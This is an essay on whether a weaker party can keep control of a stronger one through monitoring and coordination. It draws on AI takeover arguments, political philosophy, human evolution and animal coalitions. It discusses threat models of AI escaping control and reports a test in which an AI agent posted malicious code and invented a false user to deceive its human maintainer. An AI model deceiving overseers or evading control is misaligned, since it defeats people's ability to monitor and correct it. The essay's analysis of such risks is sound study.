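# Whether a weaker party can keep control of a stronger one through monitoring and coordination

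## What would it mean for a weaker party to control a stronger one?

People often depend on someone who is better at a task than they are. Patients depend on surgeons, shareholders on executives, and elected governments on officers who command far more force than any minister. The members of the weaker party try to stay in charge by watching the stronger one and acting together when it oversteps. Economists, political theorists and biologists have all studied when this works. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, now ask whether it could work for people who oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

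Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, doubts that a weaker party can control a stronger one. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he described a mother controlled by her baby as "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He also said that plans to keep people dominant and AI submissive would fail because much smarter systems would have "all sorts of ways to get around that" (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). By November 2026 his wording was a little softer. He told an audience in Toronto that there are "not many examples in nature" of such control, and compared a person supervising a superintelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very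 tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Readers replied in letters to the *Guardian* that slavery and political oppression are counterexamples. Slaveholders did not hold power by being cleverer than the people they enslaved, and dictators are seldom the ablest people in their countries. These cases are a good answer to the word "only" but a weaker answer to the worry behind it, because rulers and ruled were all human adults with no great gap in ability, and the rulers had weapons, laws and organisation on their side.

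A different problem with Hinton's own example is that it is unclear what the baby controls. In an interview with Lazarus for the *Spectator*, Hinton considered whether Covid counts as a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and decided that it does not, because the virus harms people but is "not in charge". The same question applies to the baby, and answering it requires defining some terms.

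### The terms

Suppose that twelve households own a block of flats together and hire an experienced manager to run it.

*Capability* is how well a party can do the tasks that matter, such as planning, persuading, inventing or fighting. The manager knows boilers, building law and the habits of local contractors, so she is more capable than any of the owners at running a building. This difference is the capability gap. *Power* is the ability to change the world as one wishes, and it depends on resources, position and allies as well as on capability. The manager has the keys and the records, but the owners have the money and the right to end the contract, so a less capable party can start out with more power.

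*Control* is the ongoing ability to limit what another party does and to enforce those limits. The owners control the manager if they can forbid her to spend more than €2,000 without a vote and can enforce that rule even when she would rather ignore it. An owner who once talked her out of buying a new lift influenced her but did not thereby control her. The owners can have control without directing the work in detail, for example by setting the budget without knowing how to mend the boiler.

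To enforce their limits, the owners need *monitoring*, which means finding out what the manager is doing, early and reliably enough to act on it. They read the bank statements and ask a second firm to price the roof. They also need *coordination*, which means several parties acting together when none could succeed alone. Dismissing the manager takes seven of the twelve votes, so one suspicious household cannot do it. Finally, they need a *sanction*, a penalty that the weaker party can impose. The owners can dismiss the manager or withhold the fee. In other cases, the sanction might be an embargo between states, a strike against an employer, or the shutdown of an AI system.

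Some rough arithmetic shows how these depend on one another. Suppose the manager could pad the roof contract and pocket €5,000, and that dismissal would cost her €40,000 in future fees. If she cares only about money, padding pays unless the chance of dismissal exceeds one in eight. If the owners have an even chance of spotting the padding, and then an even chance of finding seven votes to dismiss her, the chance of dismissal is one in four and she stays honest. If a cleverer manager's padding is spotted only one time in five, the chance of dismissal falls to one in ten and padding pays, even though the owners' rules, votes and penalties are unchanged. A cleverer manager may also find larger sums to divert, or persuade a few households that the complaints are malicious. Capability therefore affects monitoring, and much of the disagreement over who ends up in charge is about how strong that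 effect is.

By these definitions, a baby does not control its mother. It cannot set her a limit, check whether she keeps to it or replace her if she does not. Her concern for the baby protects it, as do relatives and courts that would step in if her concern failed. Hinton's explanation to Lazarus also relies on the mother's nature, because he says she cannot stand the crying. His proposal for AI depends on motives as well. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, quotes him as saying that developers must make AI systems care about people more than about themselves, and that they might manage it "because we're still in control". Under this plan, people use their current control to prepare for losing it.

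The columnist Marie Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, argues that people need governance and accountability from AI, not a dated idea of motherhood. She recalls Hinton's suggestion that a superintelligent system could handle people as an adult handles a three-year-old, by offering the digital equivalent of sweets. People would then lose control without any use of force, and perhaps without complaining.

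### Why a kind master still dominates

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued for three decades that it matters who has control even when the stronger party is kind. *Domination*, in the tradition he defends, is being subject to another party that can interfere at will and that nobody can check. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from single choices. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates the choice if it can interfere more or less as it pleases, even if it never does.

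Pettit's example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets the employee say anything at election time. The employee can speak freely only because the employer is willing. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit described a starker Roman example, a slave who has a kind and gentle master but is still a slave. In the block of flats, suppose the owners can no longer dismiss the manager, and she can cut off the heating of any household that annoys her. She is good-natured and has never done it. The households can still complain, but only because she lets them, and they have reason to be polite about it.

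Preventing domination does not require the two sides to be equally capable. Pettit considers people adequately secure when they can look one another in the eye and neither's power to interfere gives the other good reason for fear or deference. He relies largely on law to provide this security, but allows that social norms or the prospect of ostracism can be enough to keep a richer or stronger person from using some powers. Owners who can inspect the accounts and vote the manager out meet this standard, however much more she knows than they do. Domination also comes in degrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a party can lose some of its security long before anyone has total power over it.

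Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every domain. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that, with luck, such machines might decide to keep people as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A defender of friendly AI could object that a system built never to want to harm anyone is not a master. Sparrow concedes that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but maintains that if the machine could override people should it want to, they live as they do only with its permission. People would be free only if the machine could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

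Much of the argument depends on that doubt. Sparrow takes it from the literature on superintelligence, where he says it is "an article of faith" that such a system could thwart attempts to limit its power. If people could contest and reverse its decisions, it would not dominate them by Pettit's test. Sparrow shows what people would lose if control failed, even under a benevolent machine, but whether control would fail is a separate question.

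The same distinction limits a well-known reply to Hinton. The computer scientist Yann LeCun told TIME that intelligence does not correlate with wanting to take over, and that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies. He may be right about desire, which would give us less reason to fear that AI systems will seize power. But Pettit defines domination by what the stronger party can do, so a system with no wish to rule could still leave people dependent on its good behaviour.

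Control can also be wrong in itself. A slaveholder controls and dominates other people, so the examples in the *Guardian* letters show both that it is possible to control equally able people and how ugly doing so can be.

### The rival claims

The dispute is between two claims about what decides who has control.

The *capability claim* is that a party that is sufficiently more capable than another ends up in control, whatever monitoring and coordination the weaker party attempts. Its supporters often point to human dominance over other animals. The claim doesn't specify how large the gap must be. Hinton's comparison with a five-year-old and an adult implies a low threshold, since that gap already exists within one species.

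The *monitoring claim* is that the quality of monitoring and coordination determines whether a weaker party stays in control, however large the gap in capability. On this view, a less capable party stays in control if it finds out what it needs to know and acts on it together. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, hold a similar view. They think people can limit an AI system's power without matching its capability. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, collects objections that point the same way, including that superior intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage.

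These claims contradict each other only at large gaps. Someone who accepts the capability claim can still agree that good accounts keep a building manager honest. An intermediate position, the *range claim*, is that monitoring and coordination determine whether the weaker party keeps control within some range of gaps, and capability determines it beyond that range. The practical questions are where the range ends and whether people can extend it, for example by hiring an auditor who knows as much about buildings as the manager does.

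The best reason to expect the range to end somewhere comes from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and faithfully do whatever the ants have managed to specify. In his examples, the ants either permit things they cannot judge or forbid most of the help they might have had. In one version, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them there to be speared. The ants cannot object, because they could not understand what an anteater farm is even if someone tried to tell them. In another version, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus arrives, they can steer infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

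Ants are an extreme case. They cannot ask humans for an explanation, build instruments or set one human to check another, whereas people can do the equivalent with AI. Conitzer suspects that many researchers who hope to align AI with human wishes have in mind a much smaller gap in ability than the one between ants and humans. His chapter makes it hard to believe that the monitoring claim holds for every gap, but it doesn't indicate where the claim starts to fail between the cases of the building manager and the ant colony.

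### Why AI raises the question

The capability gap between human adults is limited. The owners can study building law, or replace the manager with someone equally skilled. AI developers are trying to build systems that exceed people at most tasks, and there is no known limit to how far those systems might surpass us. Hinton says, in Egan's 2026 report, that people will not be able to keep control by "just outthinking" the systems.

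In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) describes two ways people might lose control to AGI, and what would affect the outcome. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a very wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) A single system with goals its makers did not intend might achieve technological breakthroughs and use them to seize power. Or several such systems might gradually gain influence until together they were more powerful than people and than any AI systems still on people's side.

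According to Ngo, whether people keep control of AI depends on four factors. The first is the speed of AI development, since people have time to adapt their institutions if a gap opens over decades but not if it opens within months. The second is transparency, or how well people can tell what a system is doing and why, which is a form of monitoring. The third is constrained deployment, which means running a system only where its reach is limited, for instance without open access to the internet. This limits the system's power directly, just as a brilliant manager can steal less without the bank password. The fourth is political and economic coordination among people, without which one company or state can undo the caution of all the others.

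Field reports a lecture in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a British government test of an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent posted malicious code, then created a false user to help persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. In Pettit's terms, this was interference by misrepresentation, and its target was the person doing the monitoring. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models able to hack and to record each failure of containment. Hinton doubts that people can control superintelligent AI by dominating it, so his request for monitoring and coordination makes most sense if he thinks the gap between people and AI is still small enough for them to matter.

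### What would count as evidence

Any test of these claims must measure capability separately from the outcome. If an observer judges capability by who won, the capability claim is true by definition. The parties must also want different things. A manager who wants the same roof as the owners will stay within the budget under either claim, so years of harmony are little evidence of what would happen if she changed her mind.

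The capability claim would gain support from cases in which the weaker side was well informed, united and able to punish, but still lost control because the other side outwitted it. The support would be stronger if this happened regularly as the gap between the sides widened. Cases in which the weaker side lost because it was divided or badly informed provide little support, because the monitoring claim also predicts those losses.

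The most useful comparisons for testing the monitoring claim hold the gap in ability between the two parties fixed. If equally skilled managers behave well in buildings where their accounts are audited and badly where they aren't, monitoring explains the difference. But such comparisons usually involve small gaps, where hardly anyone disputes that monitoring works. Supporting the claim requires examples of weaker parties that kept control of much stronger ones that had different goals.

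Evidence for the range claim would show that extra monitoring adds a lot of control when the gap between the parties is small, less when it is larger, and almost none beyond some point. Experiments with AI systems can test part of this pattern, since researchers can pair weaker overseers with stronger systems and vary the gap between them. History and biology offer fewer chances to vary the gap, but the stronger parties in those cases have real interests of their own and a lot to gain.

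## Did humans come to dominate other species through intelligence or through cooperation?

Supporters of the capability claim usually begin with humans' power over other species. Humans decide how much forest gorillas keep, for example. If humans gained this power by being more intelligent than other animals, a more intelligent AI might gain similar power over humans. The implications for AI are less clear if humans gained it by sharing knowledge and working together.

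### The second species argument

Ngo named this worry the "second species" argument, because advanced AI could leave humanity as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), breaks it into three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" surpasses us in those abilities, it will decide what happens from then on, and most of what could have been good about the future will be lost.
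3. AI will be that species.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019). He calls it the gorilla problem and defines it as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Campanella (2024) explains the evolutionary background to the name in *Which AI Risks Matter?* The human and gorilla lines split about ten million years ago, and the two species still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, so a small biological difference seems to have had enormous consequences.

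The first step is not enough to support the second. A more capable species that wanted the same things as humans would have no reason to ruin humanity's future. Ngo's fuller version therefore adds that the AI systems would be autonomous agents and would pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human ones.

The first step is a historical claim that depends on what "cognitive abilities" means. AI Impacts notes that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. The computer scientist Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, grants that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but says this is little comfort to animals that survive only because humans allow it. He is right that chimpanzees are at our mercy regardless of how good their memory is, but the example also shows that only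 some mental abilities bring power.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that the ability that matters most is learning from other people, and that no human is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. Their example is a person stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. She needs clothing made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the hair is the right thickness. To make waterproof boots, she needs a bone needle that leaves holes narrower than the thread. She has no wood to burn, so she must carve a stone lamp and fuel it with seal fat, and to get the fat she must know how to find the seals' breathing holes under the snow and strike through them. The Inuit of the region could do all this because earlier generations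 had worked it out piece by piece.

In the 1840s, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition at that island. His men had two well-equipped ships, a large library and food for three years, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik people how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison is imperfect, since Franklin had two ships' crews to feed. But the Netsilik had lived on the island for centuries, so it could support people who knew how to live there.

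The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a cleaner test, because only their knowledge changed. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. For about forty years, the survivors had no kayaks, fish spears, or bows and arrows. They remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew.

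Researchers call this process *cumulative culture*, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones knew until the know-how exceeds anything one person could invent. Copying alone does not produce it. Boyd and colleagues describe models in which imitators do well while they are rare because they avoid the effort of experimenting. As they spread, more of them copy other imitators, and more of what they copy is out of date. Imitation spreads until imitators do no better than people who learn on their own, and the population is then no better adapted than one without imitators. Copying makes the population better adapted only if it also helps the group produce better knowledge. This happens when people copy selectively, for instance by experimenting where that is easy and imitating where it is hard, or by imitating whoever is most successful.

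People can improve a tool in this way without understanding it. In 1824, a respected Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, imitating a ship's rudder, to hold the boat steady while he aimed a gun. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied it. Their versions were even worse, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where the plates turned out to keep the kayak straight. Fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel.

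Joseph Henrich, the third author of *The cultural niche*, later made the case at book length in *The Secret of Our Success*. In a passage that DeLong quotes in *what is man that thou art mindful*, Henrich describes humans as weak, slow and "not so impressive" in problem-solving tests against other apes. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that builds on the book, goes much further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none".

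### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children who could talk but had not started school. The children should have been ahead on every task if humans have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on social tasks if humans have a special talent for learning from others.

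| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

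The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. The widest gap was in social learning, where an experimenter showed the participant how to solve a simple but not obvious problem and then let them try it.

The averages for the physical tasks hide some large differences. When the task was to pull in a reward with a stick, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23 per cent of the children. The children did better on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden (85 per cent against 61). Herrmann and colleagues concede that this could also mean humans are unusually good at inferring hidden causes of every kind, including other people's intentions. That would be a general reasoning ability with social uses.

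The experiment also compared toddlers with much older chimpanzees, ten years old on average, which limits what we can conclude from the scores. They are good evidence about the abilities humans have before schooling, but they do not show that human adults reason about the physical world no better than chimpanzees. Adults plainly reason better, and the experiment cannot show how much of their advantage comes from culture rather than larger brains.

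The results are also evidence against the extreme view in *Limits to Learning*. Individuals learn from a demonstration with their own minds, and the children did this far better than the apes. Humans may owe their dominant position to shared knowledge, but they could share it because each had mental abilities that other apes lack.

### The Stone Age genius and the elephant

Grace illustrates the importance of shared knowledge by comparing Alice, an imaginary Stone Age genius, with Bob, an imaginary average American of the twenty-first century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Bob has inherited thousands of years of discoveries. He can also coordinate with other people far better, using tools such as banks and instant messaging, while Alice might have an occasional meeting of several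 tribes.

The example shows that a difference in inherited knowledge can outweigh any difference in talent between two humans. Grace acknowledges that people like Alice made the discoveries Bob enjoys, so the example doesn't show that talent is unimportant. To find out how much talent matters, we need to hold inherited knowledge fixed and vary talent.

Grace makes this comparison among people who live in the same society. She says that geniuses today live much as average people do, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Income and comfort are only rough measures of power, but the cleverest people do not seem to run the world either. However, all of these people can read, talk and follow instructions. Ability matters enormously once the comparison includes chimpanzees. Boyd and colleagues note that chimpanzees raised with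 great effort among humans do not become like humans. A chimpanzee in Bob's kitchen has access to the same cultural inheritance as Bob but can use almost none of it.

Grace's other well-known example is that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. This is weak evidence, because elephants would gain little from ruling gnats. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, offers a fairer test. Leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would benefit from controlling them. They have not managed to, although the author considers chimpanzees the cleverer animal. The post suggests that there is no general rule that the smarter animal wins, and that humans crossed a threshold no other animal has reached. This explanation fits the cases better, but because only one species has crossed it, nobody can tell from the animal record whether a higher threshold exists.

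### How a small difference could grow

A simple model shows how ability and sharing could combine. Suppose each generation makes *d* useful discoveries and passes on a fraction *r* of what it knows. Its stock of knowledge stops growing when losses equal discoveries, at *d*/(1 − *r*). With ten discoveries per generation, a group that passes on half its knowledge levels off at 20 items, one that passes on 90 per cent at 100, and one that passes on 99 per cent at 1,000. Doubling the number of discoveries only doubles each of these totals.

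The numbers are invented, but they suggest why the two explanations of human dominance are closer than they look. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the human advantage came from a modest edge in intelligence that compounded as each generation built on the last. Boyd and colleagues attribute the advantage mostly to the compounding, but they accept that flexible thinking also matters. In the model, a modest improvement in how well individuals learn from one another can multiply the group's knowledge many times over. The fraction of knowledge passed on also depends on things other than ability, such as whether the elders survive, which is why the Polar Inuit could lose their kayaks without becoming any less intelligent.

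The timing of humans' rise also fits the explanation based on cooperation. *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, by the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020), points out that early humans presumably had much the same potential as people today to learn language, science and mathematics, but no surrounding culture to teach them. Most of the growth in human power came long after the human brain had evolved. So intelligence mattered a great deal in the rise of humans, but mostly once they could pool it.

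### Whether AI could repeat the step

Humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having a rich language and a great deal of technology. Vinding thinks this step cannot happen twice, because anything that comes later can only improve on what already exists. He adds that people understand enough physics, economics and game theory to grasp the general nature of any future intelligence, whereas chimpanzees understand almost nothing about human affairs.

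This is a good reason to doubt that people would be as helpless before AI as chimpanzees are before us. But monitoring requires more than general understanding. The owners of the block of flats may understand what fraud is and still not notice which invoice the manager has padded. One of Vinding's own examples shows how much a smaller gap can matter. He estimates that perfect chess play would have a rating of about 3600, against a human record of 2882. That gap of about 700 points is much smaller than the one between a beginner and the champion, but the weaker side would still win only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

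AI systems may be better than people at the things the cultural explanation emphasises, so that explanation is not necessarily reassuring. Grace's best guess is that AI will easily surpass humans at extracting information from humanity's shared stock and at coordinating. She concludes that AI may be in an even stronger position than the argument from individual intelligence implies. AI systems can read far more than any person can, and a developer can copy a trained system, whereas a child takes twenty years to grow up. In the model above, exact copying would bring the fraction passed on close to one. Ngo likewise expects copying and cultural learning among AI systems to matter in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

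The cultural explanation implies that we should compare systems with whole societies rather than with individual people. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. We should therefore not expect a single system somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. Corporations, similarly, outperform individuals but have not taken over the world. A large population of systems that learn from one another is a more serious competitor.

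Even that population would depend at first on what people let it do. Much of a person's power comes from being employed, listened to, paid or elected, and people could deny AI systems these things. Some know-how is also hard to get from text, because it lies in customs, habits and the layout of factories. *Limits to Learning* goes further, arguing that AI, like people, will have to learn about the world by trial and error. It contrasts the real world with the board game Go, where a program could play against itself and generate almost unlimited experience in days. These obstacles could slow AI systems down, but they would shrink as people gave the systems more work and more records to learn from.

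Another important difference from the apes is that people can use much of what AI systems discover, whereas chimpanzees gained nothing from writing or the rifle. Grace expects moderately superhuman AI to add to people's shared knowledge, since its owners will mostly sell its work. She also notes that the relevant rival to an AI agent is a person with the best available AI tools, so the gap is smaller than a comparison with an unaided person would suggest.

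### No animal was monitoring humans

In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. Russell similarly doubts that people could switch off a superintelligent machine, because it would already have thought of the possibility and taken steps to prevent it.

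A simpler explanation for the chimpanzees' defeat is that humans did not have to outwit any system of monitoring. Chimpanzees did not know that humans were becoming dangerous to them as a species, could not have warned chimpanzees in other forests, and could punish humans only by attacking those who came near. They sometimes band together against a bully in their own group, but no species ever kept watch on humanity or organised others against it. Both the capability claim and the monitoring claim predict that animals in this position would lose, so the case cannot show what good monitoring would have achieved. The Neanderthals were much closer to humans in ability and would make a better test, but there is no record of what they knew about their rivals or tried to do about them.

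A supporter of the capability claim can reply that the apes failed to monitor humans because they were not capable enough. A gorilla that watched a surveyor all day would still not learn that a road was coming. This strong reply makes the same point as Conitzer's story of the ants. It also gives some support to the range claim, because it suggests that the weaker side cannot monitor at all when the gap is as wide as the one between humans and gorillas. People who oversee AI, however, start with language, written records, instruments and institutions for acting together. We can't tell from the animal evidence how large a gap would make these useless.

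Gorillas also never controlled humans and had no part in making them. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on evolution and AI, stresses that people can select AI systems for traits such as docility, obedience and non-aggression, much as breeders do with domestic animals. The paper accepts that superintelligent systems could be gravely dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Such selection also depends on monitoring. A breeder can usually see whether a dog bites, but a developer who cannot tell obedience from a good imitation may select for the imitation.

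## How do weaker animals and people restrain stronger individuals?

Animals that live together can watch one another all day, which gorillas could not do with humans. In many species, the strongest member of a group takes the best food and the most mates, and the others put up with it. In some groups, though, weaker members join forces and stop the strongest from getting its way.

### Bands that hold down their leaders

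The African great apes live in clear hierarchies, and so do people in kingdoms and states. But in many small societies, with communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people, the adult men are more or less political equals. Christopher Boehm, an American anthropologist who also studied wild chimpanzees, tried to explain this in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993). In his view, people in these societies are as inclined to dominate as anyone else, but the rest of the community holds down any man who tries. Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy* because the followers dominate their leaders.

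He surveyed 48 societies around the world, from small hunting bands to settled chiefdoms, and found that their members used increasingly severe sanctions. For example, if a good hunter starts telling everyone where to camp, his neighbours grumble, and he hears about it. If he carries on, they criticise him to his face or make fun of him, and if he gives orders, they ignore them. If that fails, they stop treating him as a leader and, as a last resort, kill him.

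Boehm collected reports of such killings from several continents. The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men, and Aboriginal people in parts of Arnhem Land in northern Australia killed men who tried to dominate them. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, one person could stealthily kill a domineering man at little risk, since strength is little protection against a surprise attack.

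A community could easily kill a powerful man only if he had no bodyguards or loyal police. In feuding societies, his clan would also take revenge on his killers, but the clan itself could put him to death without starting a feud.

Other anthropologists had explained this equality without any deliberate restraint. Nomads cannot carry much property, so nobody becomes much richer than anyone else. Where food is scattered and unpredictable, or people move often between bands, a leader has little to control. Boehm replied that equality is also common among settled farmers and herders, to whom many of these explanations do not apply. He observed that egalitarian societies generally have small local groups and strongly disapprove of bossiness. The settled cases show that nomadic life cannot explain everything, but small size could still matter a great deal, because it is much easier to keep an eye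 on everyone in a camp of forty people than in a city.

The evidence for deliberate control is also weaker than a list of killings suggests. Boehm thought that when followers are vigilant and leaders know it, control becomes so routine that a visiting anthropologist may hardly notice it. He may be right, but then both visible sanctions and their absence can be taken as support for his theory. The motives behind killings are also hard to establish. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed people they took for sorcerers, because the anthropologist who studied them did not believe they were consciously singling out aggressive people. The executions of murderers among the !Kung and the Inuit are ambiguous too, because a community may want to stop a killer whether or not he wants to rule it.

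Boehm's survey also has a selection problem, because he based his general argument on societies that were still egalitarian when anthropologists described them. Any bands that strong men had taken over would have been excluded, so we cannot use the survey to estimate how often collective restraint fails. It is still good evidence that small communities can restrain a domineering man, and that many have done so on purpose.

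### Female coalitions among bonobos

Biologists can count wins and losses, which anthropologists usually can't do. Bonobos are an especially useful case because males are larger than females. Males are also larger in chimpanzees, the bonobos' closest relatives, and they dominate all the females in their community before they are fully grown.

In *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025) combined records from six wild communities at three field sites. The records cover 30 community-years (one community observed for one year) and include 1,786 conflicts between a male and a female that ended with one of them submitting. Females won 61 per cent of these conflicts. Their share ranged from 18 per cent in one community in 2016 to 100 per cent in another in 1998, which let the researchers examine which factors were associated with female success.

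Surbeck and colleagues tested three explanations for how females gain power over males. The first was that males who keep losing fights with other males become easier to beat, so females should do better in communities with more males. The second was that males gain less from aggression when several females appear fertile at once, because no male can guard them all. The researchers found no sign of either pattern. The data supported the third explanation, that females gain power by attacking males together. Females won more of their one-on-one conflicts with males in communities and years with more female coalitions.

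Such coalitions were infrequent. Observers saw one about every 11 days in the most active community and one every 204 days in the least active. Males were the target in 85 per cent of them. In two communities between 2016 and 2018, at most 2 of 57 coalition attacks on males caused known injuries, but some males stayed away from the community for days or weeks afterwards. An occasional joint attack may therefore be enough to make males give way to a lone female.

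The link between coalitions and female power is based on only 15 community-years of data from five communities. Surbeck and colleagues analysed it using two measures of female power and two versions of the statistical model for each. The association was positive in all four analyses but fell just short of statistical significance in two. Causation could also run the other way, since females who already outrank the males may be more willing to attack them.

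Bonobos are also unusual. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* reports that in group-living primate species, females win an average of only 18 per cent of contests with males. Females are more often dominant in species whose males and females have similar-sized bodies and canine teeth. Bonobo males are larger than females, but the difference is smaller than in chimpanzees, and Surbeck and colleagues suggest that this may make it easier for females to gain power through coalitions. This fits the range claim, although the range here is one of strength rather than intelligence.

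### Hyenas and the threat of support

Female spotted hyenas usually outrank males, but they are also slightly heavier on average, so this is not a case of a physically weaker side controlling a stronger one. The species is still a useful test because researchers can compare the effects of body weight and of having allies.

Vullioud, Davidian and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater in *Social support drives female dominance in the spotted hyaena*. The team analysed 4,133 contests among 748 hyenas from eight clans, according to Leibniz-IZW's *The power of social support*. CNRS News' *hyena girl power explained* reports that the contests took place between 1996 and 2017, and that the researchers identified winners by behaviour such as lunging, chasing or biting, and losers by retreating or cowering. They then used family trees and observations of past support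 to predict which contestant each of the other clan members would have helped.

When two hyenas clashed, the one with more potential supporters almost always won. Once the researchers took support into account, body mass and sex made a negligible difference. Females had more support mainly because males usually leave home to join another clan, where they have no relatives. Females dominated almost completely in clans with many immigrant males, but males won almost as often as females where many males had stayed in their birth clan.

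The supporters did not have to do anything. Vullioud told Leibniz-IZW that what matters is "how confident a hyaena is of receiving support if needed". A hyena that expects to face its opponent's whole family has good reason to back down at once.

A later study, *Evaluating drivers of female dominance in the spotted hyena* (2022), disputes how much help from allies explains female dominance. It uses 30 years of observations from three clans in Kenya's Maasai Mara reserve and measures the help that hyenas actually received. Adult males were two to three times as likely as adult females to get help when they attacked. Females made immigrant males submit at least as easily without help as with it. Adult males who still lived with their own relatives submitted without provocation about 70 per cent more often than females did, a difference that the loss of allies cannot explain.

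These results make it unlikely that social support is the full explanation, and they suggest that females are also more aggressive by temperament. They are weaker evidence against the idea that potential support wins contests. If males submit immediately because a female's allies might step in, observers will seldom see the allies do so, and the fights they do join may be the difficult ones. The 2022 paper acknowledges that support can affect a contest even when no ally joins in. Deciding between the two accounts would require measuring potential and actual support in the same clans.

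### Insects that police one another

Bonobos and hyenas sanction rivals in open conflicts. Social insects come closer to monitoring in the everyday sense, because workers search for evidence of cheating and destroy it. In most species of ants, bees and wasps, the queen lays nearly all the eggs, but workers have functional ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers remove many of these eggs, and in some species they also attack nestmates whose ovaries are developing. Biologists call this *worker policing*.

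A worker has a genetic reason to cheat by laying her own eggs. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* explains that she is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. She shares half her genes with a son and only a quarter with a brother. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with. It is three-eighths if the queen mated once, a quarter if she mated with two males equally, and closer to one-eighth if she mated with many. If the queen has had many mates, each worker would therefore do best by laying eggs while stopping other workers from doing so. When all the workers do this, very few succeed in producing sons of their own.

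Relatedness is only one reason to police. According to *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, biologists long gave too little attention to how worker reproduction harms the colony. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) likewise attributes policing partly to colony efficiency. This matters for the comparison with people because it means policing can benefit a group's members even when they have no special family reason to prevent cheating.

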